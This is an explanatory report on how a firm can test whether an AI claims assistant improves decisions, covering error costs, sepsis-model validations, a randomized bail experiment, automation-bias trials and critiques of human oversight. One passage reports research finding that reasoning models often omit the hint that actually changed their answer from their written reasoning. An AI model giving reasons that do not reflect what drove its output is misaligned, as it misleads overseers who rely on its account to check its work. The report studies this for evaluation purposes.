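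The insurer also needs to know whether handlers get better results with the assistant than without it. If they would have made the same decisions anyway, the assistant does not improve those decisions, however accurate it is. If its warning leads to a £1,200 investigation of a £900 claim, the insurer may lose money even when the warning is correct.

*Man and Machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, similarly distinguishes how well a tool predicts, how its predictions compare with those of humans, and how its advice changes judges' decisions. It finds substantial gaps in what researchers know about the effect on judges.

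### A model's account of its own reasons

The reasons the assistant gives for a recommendation, like its stated confidence, are only more text from the same model. Nothing in how a language model works ensures that those reasons match the computation that produced the recommendation.

Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one answer. When the hint made a model switch to that answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. Both models are now old, and exam questions differ from insurance claims, so the insurer can't apply these percentages to its own assistant.

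A firm can test whether the reason an AI assistant gives for a recommendation is what decided it. Suppose the assistant recommends refusing a burglary claim, citing the customer's failure to report it within the 14-day deadline. The customer took 16 days. A tester changes the reporting date in a copy of the file so that the delay is only 10 days. If the assistant still recommends refusal and gives a new reason, the deadline probably did not decide the matter. The tester can also change something that should make no difference, such as the customer's name, and check whether the recommendation changes. As in an adversarial test, she should run each version about 20 times.

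Explanations are still useful as a list of statements to check. A handler can look up the clause the assistant cites and see whether the date is right, which helps show whether the file supports the decision. But the handler can't learn from any explanation that the customer sold his bicycle, or what staff would have done without the assistant.

### What the errors cost

Suppose investigators establish the right decision for each of 1,000 claims and find that 820 are valid. The AI would refuse 40 valid claims and pay 20 invalid ones. Staff working without it would refuse 20 valid claims and pay 60 invalid ones. The AI is therefore right on 94% of claims and staff on 92%.

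The insurer puts the cost of a wrongful refusal at £2,000, including the harm to the customer, and the cost of a wrongful payment at £500. The AI makes fewer errors than the staff, but more of them are wrongful refusals, so on these figures its errors cost £90,000 and the staff's cost £70,000.

| Per 1,000 claims | AI alone | Staff alone | Pay if either would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid claims refused | 40 | 20 | 10 |
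| Invalid claims paid | 20 | 60 | 70 |
| Accuracy | 94% | 92% | 92% |
| Cost of errors | £90,000 | £70,000 | £55,000 |

The last column assumes that the AI and staff make 20 of their errors on the same claims, 10 of each kind. If the insurer paid whenever either would pay, the only valid claims left unpaid would be the 10 that both refuse. The errors would then cost less than those of the AI or staff alone, even though accuracy would be no higher than that of staff. This works only if staff decide each claim before they see the AI's decision. The figures leave out the cost of staff time.

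The ranking depends on the ratio between the two costs. The AI is cheaper than staff if a wrongful refusal costs less than twice as much as a wrongful payment, and more expensive if it costs more than that. Here it costs four times as much, so the staff are cheaper. If the insurer counted only its own cost of handling complaints, say £300 per wrongful refusal, the AI's errors would seem to cost £22,000 and the staff's £36,000. The AI would look cheaper only because the customers' losses were left out. The insurer should therefore agree the costs before it sees the results, and report the ratio at which its conclusion would change.

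### Why a firm's own records can mislead it

The insurer will rarely know the right decision for all 1,000 claims, and it will learn some of them late, so it should compare staff and AI decisions of the same age. Suppose a tenth of wrongful payments come to light within three months and half within a year. If a manager compares claims that staff decided a year ago with claims that the AI decided three months ago, he will find 30 of the staff's 60 wrongful payments but only 2 of the AI's 20. Staff will seem to have made fifteen times as many wrongful payments as the AI, when they made three times as many.

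Other outcomes are never known. A lender that refuses 3,000 of 10,000 applicants can learn how many of the other 7,000 repaid, but not how many of the 3,000 would have. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because earlier decisions determine which outcomes are observed. A new model could predict repayment very well among the 7,000 and still be useless for deciding whom else to approve.

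A decision can also change the outcome that the firm later uses to judge it. When the assistant flags a claim as suspicious, an investigator may find an inflated item, but she would have found one in many unflagged claims too if she had investigated them. If the assistant wrongly refuses a claim and the customer gives up, the refusal looks correct in the insurer's records.

The insurer has thousands of past human decisions, but scoring the AI against them would count the staff's errors as correct. An AI that agreed with every past decision would score 100% while repeating the staff's 80 errors per 1,000 claims.

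A widely used model for predicting sepsis, a severe and sometimes fatal reaction to infection, had this weakness. Epic Systems, which supplies patient-record software, sold the model to US hospitals. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic developed it using cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis, and counted sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened. The model therefore learned to predict whether and when clinicians would recognise sepsis, which they sometimes miss.

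*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model at Michigan's hospital system. The researchers used a definition of sepsis closer to the one US health agencies use, and ignored scores that came after a clinician had acted. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a random patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, and the researchers found 0.63.

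Wong, Otles and colleagues studied 38,455 hospital stays, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. The model raised an alert in 6,971 stays, or 18%, but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67%. Only about 12% of the stays with an alert involved sepsis. They also examined what the alerts added to ordinary care. Of the patients with sepsis, the model identified only 183, or 7%, who had not received antibiotics in time. This result comes closer to measuring whether the system improves on ordinary care, though it does not show whether an alert would have helped those 183 patients.

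Later tests of the same model gave widely different results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies covering more than 900,000 cases and found an AUC of 0.65. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. An insurer that buys a claims model should expect similar variation and test the model on its own claims, whatever results the supplier reports.

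### Deciding the same cases again

The most direct check is to have experienced handlers decide a sample of claims again without knowing what the assistant recommended, what the first handler decided or what happened later. They should see each file as it was on the day of the decision. If they knew that the police had later found the bicycle, they would notice warning signs that nobody could reasonably have spotted at the time.

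Blind re-decision is good evidence of whether a decision was right on the information available. As with graded answers, two experts should decide some of the files separately. If they disagree on 6% of those files, an assistant that disagrees with one of them on 7% agrees with that expert about as often as a colleague does. The method cannot expose a fraud that left no trace in the file. It also misses errors that the experts share, such as when the whole department has misread a clause for years.

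In a shadow run, the assistant processes real claims, but staff decide them without seeing its recommendations. The insurer can then review the claims on which they disagree. In the example above, the assistant makes 60 errors and staff make 80, with both wrong on 20 claims, so they disagree on 100 of the 1,000 claims. Experts who review those 100 without knowing who made each decision should side with the assistant on 60 and with staff on 40.

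By reading only a tenth of the files, the insurer has learned that the AI makes 20 fewer errors per 1,000 claims. The same 100 files also show that the AI's errors cost £20,000 more than the staff's (£65,000 against £45,000), the same gap as before. But the 20 shared errors are among the 900 unread claims, on which the AI and staff agree. To estimate the total error rate, the insurer also has to review a random sample of those claims.

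A shadow run tests the system on current claims instead of old ones, without putting any customer at risk from the AI. It cannot show what handlers will do once they see the recommendations, or how claimants will behave once they know that an AI reads their files.

The insurer can also run a rival system on the same claims. This could be another language model or a simple rule, such as paying every claim under £500 that has a receipt and sending the rest to staff. NIST's *Manage*, the part of its playbook on responding to AI risks, recommends that organisations consider workable non-AI alternatives. If the assistant barely beats the simple rule, the insurer has little reason to accept its extra risks. The comparison shows which system does better on these claims, but both could still be bad.

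In 2022 Epic released version 2 of its sepsis prediction model, trained on a consensus clinical definition of sepsis, as *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. Staff received alerts from the new model, while the old one ran silently as a shadow run for comparison.

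Version 2 had an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92, depending on the health system, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old model. It was better at every site, but it still produced many false alarms. With the alert threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. That threshold ranged from 14 to 37 out of 100 across sites, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get far too many alerts or far too few.

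The 60% figure also leaves out some patients. On Epic's advice, the study ignored scores from the first hour when no blood count was available, and excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour. At the University of Michigan this removed 30% of sepsis cases. If these count as missed, the model caught about 42% there (0.6 × 0.7). Anyone reading a supplier's accuracy figure should ask which cases the supplier left out.

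The model's alerts may have made it look more accurate by influencing the outcome it was predicting. An alert can prompt a doctor to order antibiotics and a culture, and the study's definition of sepsis depends partly on those orders. Wong, Currey and colleagues think this effect was limited, because the sepsis rate stayed close to its earlier level and the hospitals had already used alerts from the old model. They would have preferred to run both models without sending alerts, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care.

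This is much better evidence about the model's predictions than the developer's own tests, because it comes from live use at several sites. The study was not designed to test whether the alerts saved lives. As of August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the original model.

### Letting chance decide who gets the AI

To find out whether the AI improves results, a firm needs to know what would have happened without it. The most reliable way to estimate this is to choose at random which cases get the AI's advice and compare their results with those of the other cases. With enough cases, the two groups will be similar in everything except the advice, so a clear difference in results comes from the advice.

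Random assignment also solves part of the selective labels problem. Suppose a lender randomly divides 2,000 applicants into two equal groups, and its officers see an AI's advice for only one group. They approve 700 applicants in each. With advice, 665 repay and 35 default; without it, 650 repay and 50 default. Nobody knows how many of the refused applicants would have repaid, but because the groups were formed at random, both should contain about the same number of people who would repay if approved. The officers approve 15 more of those people when they have advice, so they must wrongly refuse about 15 fewer. They also approve 15 fewer people who default, for a total of about 30 fewer errors per 1,000 applicants, apart from chance variation.

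Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues set out this reasoning in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) and applied it to an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin. After an arrest there, a judge decides whether to demand a cash deposit or release the person on a signed promise to return. An algorithm calculates risk scores from the person's age and criminal history, and a formula turns the scores into a recommendation. The judge saw the recommendation in a randomly chosen half of cases.

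The study covered 1,891 cases. Cash bail counted as an error if the person would have behaved well after release without it, and release counted as an error if the person then missed a court date or was arrested again. The judge's decision differed from the algorithm's recommendation in about 30% of cases when the judge had not seen the recommendation and in about 24% when the judge had. The advice therefore had some influence, but it did not significantly reduce the judge's errors. A firm that measured success by how often staff accept the AI's recommendations would have wrongly concluded that the advice improved decisions.

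The experiment had no group in which the algorithm decided alone. When the judge set bail and the algorithm would have released the person, nobody could observe what would have happened after release. The researchers could calculate only a range for the difference between the algorithm and the judge, but that range was narrow enough to show that the algorithm would have imposed more unnecessary cash bail than the judge.

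They also calculated how the comparison changes with the weight given to each error. For missed court dates, the judge alone was better than the algorithm alone if an unnecessary demand for bail was at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed date. For violent crime, the judge was better if an unnecessary demand for bail was more than 0.35 times as bad as a violent crime. Below these ratios the comparison was inconclusive, and the algorithm was not clearly better at any ratio they tried, from 0.01 to 100. The insurer can report its own results this way when its managers disagree about how bad a wrongful refusal is.

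The paper also tested Llama 3, an open language model, on the same facts the algorithm used. It too would have imposed unnecessary bail more often than the judge did. Llama 3 is now old and was given only a short list of facts, so this is weak evidence about what a current model could do with a full case file.

Ben-Michael and colleagues published the study in a scientific journal in September 2025 but still describe the results as interim. The results cover about 40% of the experiment's cases, come from one county and concern a simple scoring formula. The conclusion nevertheless fits the wider research, as *Man and Machine* finds that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions.

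The insurer could run the same kind of experiment by showing handlers the assistant's recommendation on a random half of claims. To detect a fall in the error rate from 8% to 6%, it would need about 2,550 claims in each group, by the earlier formula for comparing two fault rates. That is about five months' claims, and experts would have to establish the right decision for each. If the insurer cares most about wrongful refusals, which are rarer, it would need more claims.

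Claimants should not know which group they are in, or they might behave differently. Handlers may also learn from the recommendations they see and apply the lesson to claims in the other group, which would hide part of the assistant's effect. In the court study, the researchers used only first arrests to reduce this kind of influence between cases. The insurer could instead give the assistant to randomly chosen handlers, but with thirty handlers the two groups might differ a lot by chance.

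Randomly assigning advice doesn't show the lender whether the applicants its officers always refuse would repay. To find out, it can approve a few of them at random. Suppose it lends to 150 of the 3,000 people it would otherwise refuse, and 120 repay. The lender can then estimate that about 80% of the 3,000 would have repaid, give or take 6 percentage points. If it needs 90% to repay to break even, refusing the group as a whole makes sense, but it might find that some kinds of applicant repay much more often. At £1,500 per default, the 30 defaults would cost the lender £45,000.

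This method is unacceptable when a wrong approval could seriously hurt someone. A court should not release dangerous people at random to improve its statistics, and a lender should not lend to people who clearly cannot afford the debt. If the lender excludes the riskiest applicants, it learns nothing about them. The insurer can usually avoid the problem, because it can investigate a claim fully without paying it. It should investigate a random sample of both refused and paid claims.

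### Reusing past decisions and appeals

A firm may be able to estimate how a new system would have performed from decisions it has already made. It takes the past cases in which the new system would have decided the same way, and gives more weight to those in which that decision was unusual. Statisticians call this inverse probability weighting:

estimated average result = (1/n) × Σ (mᵢ × yᵢ / pᵢ)

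Here n is the number of past cases, and Σ sums over them. For case i, yᵢ is the result, and mᵢ is 1 if the new system would have made the same decision as the firm and 0 if not. pᵢ is the probability that the old process would make the firm's decision, given the recorded facts.

Suppose the insurer has been choosing at random which claims to pay without an inspection. It paid 720 of 800 small claims (90%) and 40 of 200 large ones (20%) this way. A later audit found that 36 of those small payments and 8 of those large ones were wrongful. A new system would skip the inspection for every claim, and the insurer wants to know how many wrongful payments would follow.

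The simple average is 5.8% (44 wrongful payments out of 760). This is too low because large claims go wrong more often and are scarce among the uninspected claims. With weights, the 36 errors count as 40 (36 / 0.9) and the 8 count as 40 (8 / 0.2), so the estimate is 80 wrongful payments per 1,000 claims, or 8%.

The method works only if the old process had some chance of making each decision that the new system would make, a condition statisticians call overlap. If the insurer always inspected claims above £10,000, weighting cannot show what would happen to such claims without an inspection. Very small probabilities also make the estimate unstable, because a claim whose decision had a 1% probability counts as 100 claims.

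The recorded facts must also include everything that influenced both the decision and the result, a condition called unconfoundedness. Suppose handlers had skipped inspections when a customer sounded honest on the phone, and nobody recorded this impression. The uninspected claims would then be more honest than the others, and the formula would overrate the new system. Ben-Michael and colleagues point out that human decisions often depend on things researchers cannot observe. Their method needs these conditions to hold only for who receives the advice, not for the judge's decisions, and random assignment guarantees that they do.

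Reweighting is therefore most reliable when software made the past choices at random and recorded the probabilities, and much less reliable when handlers used their own judgement. Past claims must also resemble future ones, and one decision must not affect the result of another. If fraudsters learned that the insurer had stopped inspecting large claims, they would submit more of them, and the insurer could not predict how many from past data.

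Appeals show the insurer the correct decision on some claims without an experiment, but only on refused claims whose customers complain. Suppose the AI refuses 200 of the 1,000 claims, 40 of them wrongly. If a quarter of the wrongly refused customers appeal, and 5% of the correctly refused customers do, the insurer receives 18 appeals. A careful review should uphold 10 of them, so the insurer would find 10 of the 40 wrongful refusals and none of the 20 wrongful payments.

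The share of appeals that succeed, 56% in this example, is a poor measure of the error rate because customers with good cases are more likely to appeal. The number of appeals is also a poor measure, since it might halve if the insurer rewrote its refusal letters to sound more final, even if the error rate stayed the same. The details of each case are more useful. If 7 of the 10 successful appeals concern the same clause, the insurer should reopen every refusal under that clause, including those of customers who never complained.

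### Checking groups of customers separately

Good overall results can hide poor treatment of one group. Suppose that 164 of the 820 valid claims come from customers whose first language is not English. The AI wrongly refuses 16 of these claims (9.8%) and 24 of the other 656 (3.7%), while staff wrongly refuse 2.4% in each group. A gap as large as the AI's would rarely arise by chance, and a firm could not detect it from the 94% accuracy figure alone.

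The insurer should compare how often it refuses valid claims in each group, because overall refusal rates could differ for a legitimate reason, such as more people in one group claiming for something their policy excludes. The insurer should also compare how often it pays invalid claims, because a system that tends to pay invalid claims from one group and refuse valid claims from another can be equally accurate for both. NIST recommends breaking results down by characteristics such as race, age, gender, ethnicity, ability and region.

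The court experiment shows why the comparison has to cover the final decisions as well as the AI's recommendations. The algorithm alone would have imposed unnecessary bail especially often on non-white arrestees, although it did not use race as an input. An early analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), found that the advice did not substantially affect racial differences in the judge's decisions. It found some signs that the advice made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards men with high risk scores.

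Wong, Currey and colleagues compared the accuracy of Epic's second model across patients grouped by age, sex, race and ethnicity. Accuracy varied with how common sepsis was in each group, but they found no other major difference. However, the study counted sepsis only in patients who eventually received cultures and antibiotics. If doctors had overlooked sepsis more often in one group, the comparison would have left out those cases.

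If a group submits only 20 valid claims a month, one wrongful refusal moves its rate from 0% to 5%, so the insurer has to combine many months of data or have experts review every claim from that group. The insurer may also lack the information to compare groups, since insurers do not always record a customer's ethnicity or first language, and the law may restrict how they collect it. The insurer can still test the assistant by running the same file through it with only the name or the quality of the English changed. If the recommendation changes consistently, the insurer has found a problem without collecting customers' personal characteristics.

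## Does human review catch the errors?

Human review catches some of an AI system's errors, but reviewers miss others and sometimes overrule correct recommendations. Review helped a great deal in some experiments and did more harm than good in others, so a firm has to measure how well its own reviewers perform.

Firms have sensible reasons for having a person review an AI system's decisions before they take effect. A claims handler can phone the claimant, recognise a situation that nobody thought of when writing the policy, and answer for the decision afterwards. Lawmakers rely on reviewers too. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

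### What a reviewer needs

To catch errors, the handler at the invented insurer needs the whole claim file. If she sees only the assistant's summary, she can check whether the recommendation follows from it, but not whether the summary is true. She also needs time to read the file, enough knowledge to recognise a misread clause, and the authority to disagree. If agreeing takes one click and disagreeing takes a two-page form, that authority is mostly nominal.

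*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing by the European Data Protection Supervisor, adds that reviewers need "fitting intentions", meaning they want to protect the people affected. It describes several cases in which staff could formally object but rarely did. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much help they got. Advisers could overrule it, but they had too many cases and too little training, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, software compared welfare recipients' declared income with tax records and produced debt notices. Staff were supposed to check the notices, but their targets rewarded volume, and many processed them without a proper review.

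Reviewers may also use their discretion to favour the firm. The EDPS reports experiments by the European Commission's research service with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. The professionals were no more inclined to follow a system designed to reduce bias than one that was not, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. If the insurer rewards handlers for keeping payouts low, it should expect them to question recommendations to pay and accept recommendations to refuse with little scrutiny.

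### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's recommendation when their own judgement or other evidence should overrule it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, studies of older automation in settings such as aviation found that people both act on wrong advice and overlook problems the system fails to flag. A claims handler might refuse a valid claim because the assistant recommended refusal, or pay an inflated bill because no warning appeared.

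Reviewers are tempted to accept AI recommendations because most are correct. A handler who accepted every recommendation from the insurer's assistant would be right on 94% of claims without opening a file. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more to a system when its output is harder to verify.

Rare errors make this worse, because reviewers become less vigilant when there is seldom anything to find. Thirty handlers who share 1,000 claims a month see about 33 each, of which two have a wrong recommendation. If the assistant's accuracy rose to 99%, each handler would see one wrong recommendation every three months. Reviewers can therefore catch a smaller share of errors as the assistant improves, and a catch rate measured in the first month may not last.

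Workload also reduces scrutiny. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how repeated requests for approval tire people until they approve by reflex. Time pressure had a mixed effect in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), where pathology experts estimated whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a tissue sample. Wrong AI advice led them to abandon a correct judgement in about 7% of assessments, with or without time pressure, but their final estimates were further from the truth when they were short of time.

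### What the experiments found

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people and AI together did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. A combination can do worse than the AI alone and still beat unaided people, so this result does not mean that AI advice made people worse. According to MIT Sloan, combinations worked best in creating content and in tasks where people outperformed the AI.

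An example in In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* helps explain the result. Suppose a diagnostic program is right in 90% of cases and doctors are right in 80%. A doctor who overrules the program whenever they disagree will be right only 80% of the time. To do better than the program, she has to know which disagreements she is right about, and the program's better record suggests she often won't know.

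Those experiments mostly predate current language models. A 2024 trial with GPT-4, described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, showed the same pattern. Fifty physicians diagnosed written cases, and those with access to the model scored a median of 76%, against 74% for those without it. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues later tested workflows in which 70 clinicians got the AI's opinion either before or after forming their own. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that both workflows beat conventional resources but neither was automatically better than the AI alone.

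None of this shows what happens when the advice is wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested this in a randomised trial in Pakistan in summer 2025. The 44 physicians had all completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically, and each diagnosed six written cases. Half could consult unaltered recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of the physicians consulted the model. Those with unaltered recommendations scored 84.9%, and those with faulty ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points.

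The training clearly did not fully protect these physicians from wrong AI advice. The comparison group received correct advice on the same three cases, so the gap between the groups reflects both the harm from wrong advice and the loss of correct advice. A group working without AI would have separated the two effects, but the trial had none. The AI was also wrong in half the cases, far more often than a usable system would be.

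In a later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 trained physicians got recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of them also saw the model's usual accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case, based on accuracy ratings by three language models from different families. The physicians who saw this information scored 7.6 points higher than the others, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9. An insurer could copy the traffic light cheaply. But if the rating models make the same mistakes as the assistant, the light will be green on claims where the handler needs a warning.

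Explanations and citations can also mislead reviewers. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians each answered 16 dermatology questions, first alone and then after seeing an AI assistant's answer and its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, which is strong evidence that people can use such advice well. They corrected 110 wrong answers but also changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

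When the assistant was wrong and the physician had initially been right, physicians who thought that none of the sources supported the assistant's answer kept their own in 23 of 25 cases. Those who thought that at least one source did kept theirs in only 8 of 23. A handler may likewise give way when the assistant cites a real policy clause but misstates its content. The study's counts also imply that the assistant alone was right in 87.5% of these decisions, about five percentage points more often than the physicians who had its help. This agrees with the older finding by Vaccaro and colleagues.

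The size of automation bias varies widely between studies. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes one of the largest effects, from an experiment with 27 radiologists. When the suggested rating of a mammogram was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The suggestions came from the researchers, who had first shown the readers ten correct ones to build their trust.

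At the other extreme, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found no sign in a real-world trial that physicians copied the AI's assessments into their notes, but this doesn't show whether they would have caught an error. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used paid online participants with no stake in the task, and the effect was much weaker or absent when experts did realistic work. The insurer's handlers are experts doing their own jobs, so the highest figures probably overstate their bias. But they also review claims all day for years, which no experiment reproduces.

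### Ben Green's objection

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, doubts that firms and governments should rely on human reviewers without evidence that they catch errors. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he examined 41 policies and found that they assumed people could oversee algorithms effectively, which people mostly cannot. He argues that the policies therefore fail to help and also do harm, by making faulty algorithms look acceptable, giving agencies a false sense of security, and letting agencies and vendors shift the blame to front-line staff.

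The insurer could easily end up in this position if it buys an assistant that wrongly refuses 40 valid claims in every 1,000 and defends the purchase by saying a handler makes every decision. If a customer then complained, the provider would blame the insurer, and the insurer would blame the handler, who had six minutes to review the file.

Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm, produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and then obtain democratic approval. A private insurer has no equivalent of democratic approval, but it can do the first two.

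Defenders of oversight concede much of the criticism. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that badly designed oversight gives people responsibility without the power to prevent harm. They define oversight as a deliberate, assigned activity and judge it by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. By that standard, a signature that changes nothing is not effective oversight. They also distinguish catching errors from the harder goal of outperforming both the person and the AI working alone. A firm that has tested only whether its reviewers catch errors should not promise that harder goal.

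*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of checking human oversight. An auditor can use a checklist, asking whether reviewers have been trained and whether there is a stop button, or an empirical test can measure whether reviewers detect wrong outputs and overrule them correctly. Checklists are cheap, but a useless review can pass them. Tests are expensive, and their results may not apply to another workplace. A researcher writing in The Parliament Magazine wants such tests for every high-risk use, and wants the law to state that effective oversight may sometimes be impossible.

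The two sides disagree less than they seem to, since Green also accepts oversight that is supported by evidence. His claim that people cannot oversee AI seems too general, because the physicians studied by Chanda and colleagues corrected nearly five times as many answers as they spoiled. But the defenders offer a framework and a list of open research questions, and neither establishes whether the insurer's own handlers catch errors. If the insurer has not tested them, Green's objection applies in full.

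### What review is worth to the insurer

Without review, the assistant's errors cost the insurer £90,000 per 1,000 claims, against £70,000 for staff working alone. If handlers review every recommendation and catch 60% of the 60 errors, at the same rate for both kinds, 16 wrongful refusals and 8 wrongful payments remain. If they also wrongly reverse 2% of the 940 correct recommendations, or 19 claims, they add 9 wrongful refusals and 10 wrongful payments.

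| Per 1,000 claims | Valid claims refused | Invalid claims paid | Total errors | Cost of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 40 | 20 | 60 | £90,000 |
| Staff alone | 20 | 60 | 80 | £70,000 |
| AI with review, 60% caught | 25 | 18 | 43 | £59,000 |
| AI with review, 30% caught | 37 | 24 | 61 | £86,000 |

With a catch rate of 60%, the assistant and its reviewers do better than staff alone. With a catch rate of 30%, they do worse, and the reviewers introduce one more error than they remove. The wrong reversals cost £23,000 in both cases (9 × £2,000 + 10 × £500), so the total is

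cost of errors = £90,000 × (1 − catch rate) + £23,000

Reviewers would need to catch at least 48% of the errors for the insurer to do better than with staff alone. If they caught less than about 26%, the insurer would lose less money by accepting every recommendation unread. These figures exclude the handlers' time, and including it would raise both thresholds if review takes long.

The kind of wrong reversal matters as much as the number. If the handlers reversed 2% of correct payments and 2% of correct refusals, about 16 valid claims would be wrongly refused and only 3 invalid ones wrongly paid. Even if they caught 60% of errors, the cost would be £69,500, almost as high as for staff alone.

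### How to test the reviewers

Airports measure whether screeners pay attention by having X-ray machines occasionally insert the image of a weapon into the scan of a real bag, then show the screener whether she caught it. The insurer can similarly plant wrong recommendations among its claims. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI reviewer on financial summaries with errors that an insurer could adapt, such as figures from an earlier period, transposed digits and another company's figures. In a claim file, these might become last year's policy terms, an accident date with two digits swapped, and another customer's repair bill.

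The insurer should tell handlers that it plants errors, without saying when, and its software must stop any decision based on a planted error before a payment or letter goes out. It should also plant only a few. Ten a month would raise the number of wrong recommendations from 60 to 70, but a hundred would make errors common enough to keep everybody alert, which would inflate the measured catch rate. After ten months at ten a month, the insurer would have 100 tests. If handlers caught 60 of the errors, the true catch rate would probably be between 50% and 70%. The bottom of that range is just above the 48% at which review stops being worthwhile. Each handler would have had only three or four tests, too few to reveal much about any individual.

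Telling a handler that she missed a planted error may sharpen her attention, but perhaps only briefly. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people oversaw an AI agent that sometimes made errors with no visible sign. They resolved 12 of 24 of these hidden errors right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The numbers are small, and the paper calls the evidence suggestive.

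Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, so the insurer should also include reviewed claims in its blind re-decisions and compare the experts' verdicts with the handlers' final decisions.

Another test is to have handlers record their own decision before they see the assistant's recommendation. People defer more to an AI's recommendation when they see it first, and Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that this held even for physicians. The insurer can also count how often handlers changed their decision when only the assistant was right, and how often they kept it when only they were right. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians correctly changed their decision in 64% of the first kind of case (110 of 171) and correctly kept it in 65% of the second (31 of 48). Deciding first takes as long as working without the assistant, so the insurer may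 want to require it for only a random tenth of claims.

Override rates are easy to collect but can mislead. An audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The officers may have approved the recommendations without reading them, or the system may usually have been right. The insurer's better reviewers, who catch 60% of errors, would override 55 recommendations in 1,000 and so agree with the assistant 94.5% of the time. A reviewer who overrode 55 of the 1,000 at random would have the same override rate but catch only about three errors. The insurer therefore has to find out how many overrides were correct. The better reviewers would be correct in 36 of 55 overrides, and those who catch 30% of errors would be correct in 18 of 37.

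Time per case is most useful for flagging reviews that were too quick. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* who found a hidden defect tended to spend longer on the task, and a handler who approves a forty-page file in twenty seconds has not read it. A long time is weak evidence of careful review, because the handler may have left the file open while doing something else, and a minimum time would encourage this. Asking handlers how sure they are is not a reliable alternative, since participants who missed a defect were often highly confident.

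### Every claim, or only some?

Reviewing every claim gives each customer the same protection, but it leaves handlers less time for each claim. If the insurer has 100 hours a month for review, it can spend six minutes on each of 1,000 claims or half an hour on each of 200.

The assistant recommends refusing 200 of the 1,000 claims, and 40 of those refusals are wrong. These 40 errors cost £80,000, out of £90,000 for all the assistant's errors. Suppose handlers review only the 200 refusals, still catch 60% of the errors, and still wrongly turn ten correct refusals into payments. That leaves 16 wrongful refusals and 30 wrongful payments, which cost £47,000. This is £12,000 less than when handlers review everything, because they no longer wrongly refuse nine valid claims that the assistant would have paid. Having more time for each file might also raise the catch rate, but the insurer would have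 to test that.

If nobody reviewed the payments the AI recommends, a gang that worked out how to get a recommendation would face no further check. The insurer should therefore also review a random sample of those 800 claims, and all the very large ones. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of checks on US food aid payments, supports this kind of combined review. When the AI flagged 60% of detectable errors, 17 jurisdictions met the target if staff reviewed only flagged cases, and 25 did if staff combined flags with ordinary review. With perfect flagging, the numbers were 21 and 27. These results depend on assumed rates of detection and correction, but combined review has an advantage because ordinary review can find errors that the AI doesn't flag.

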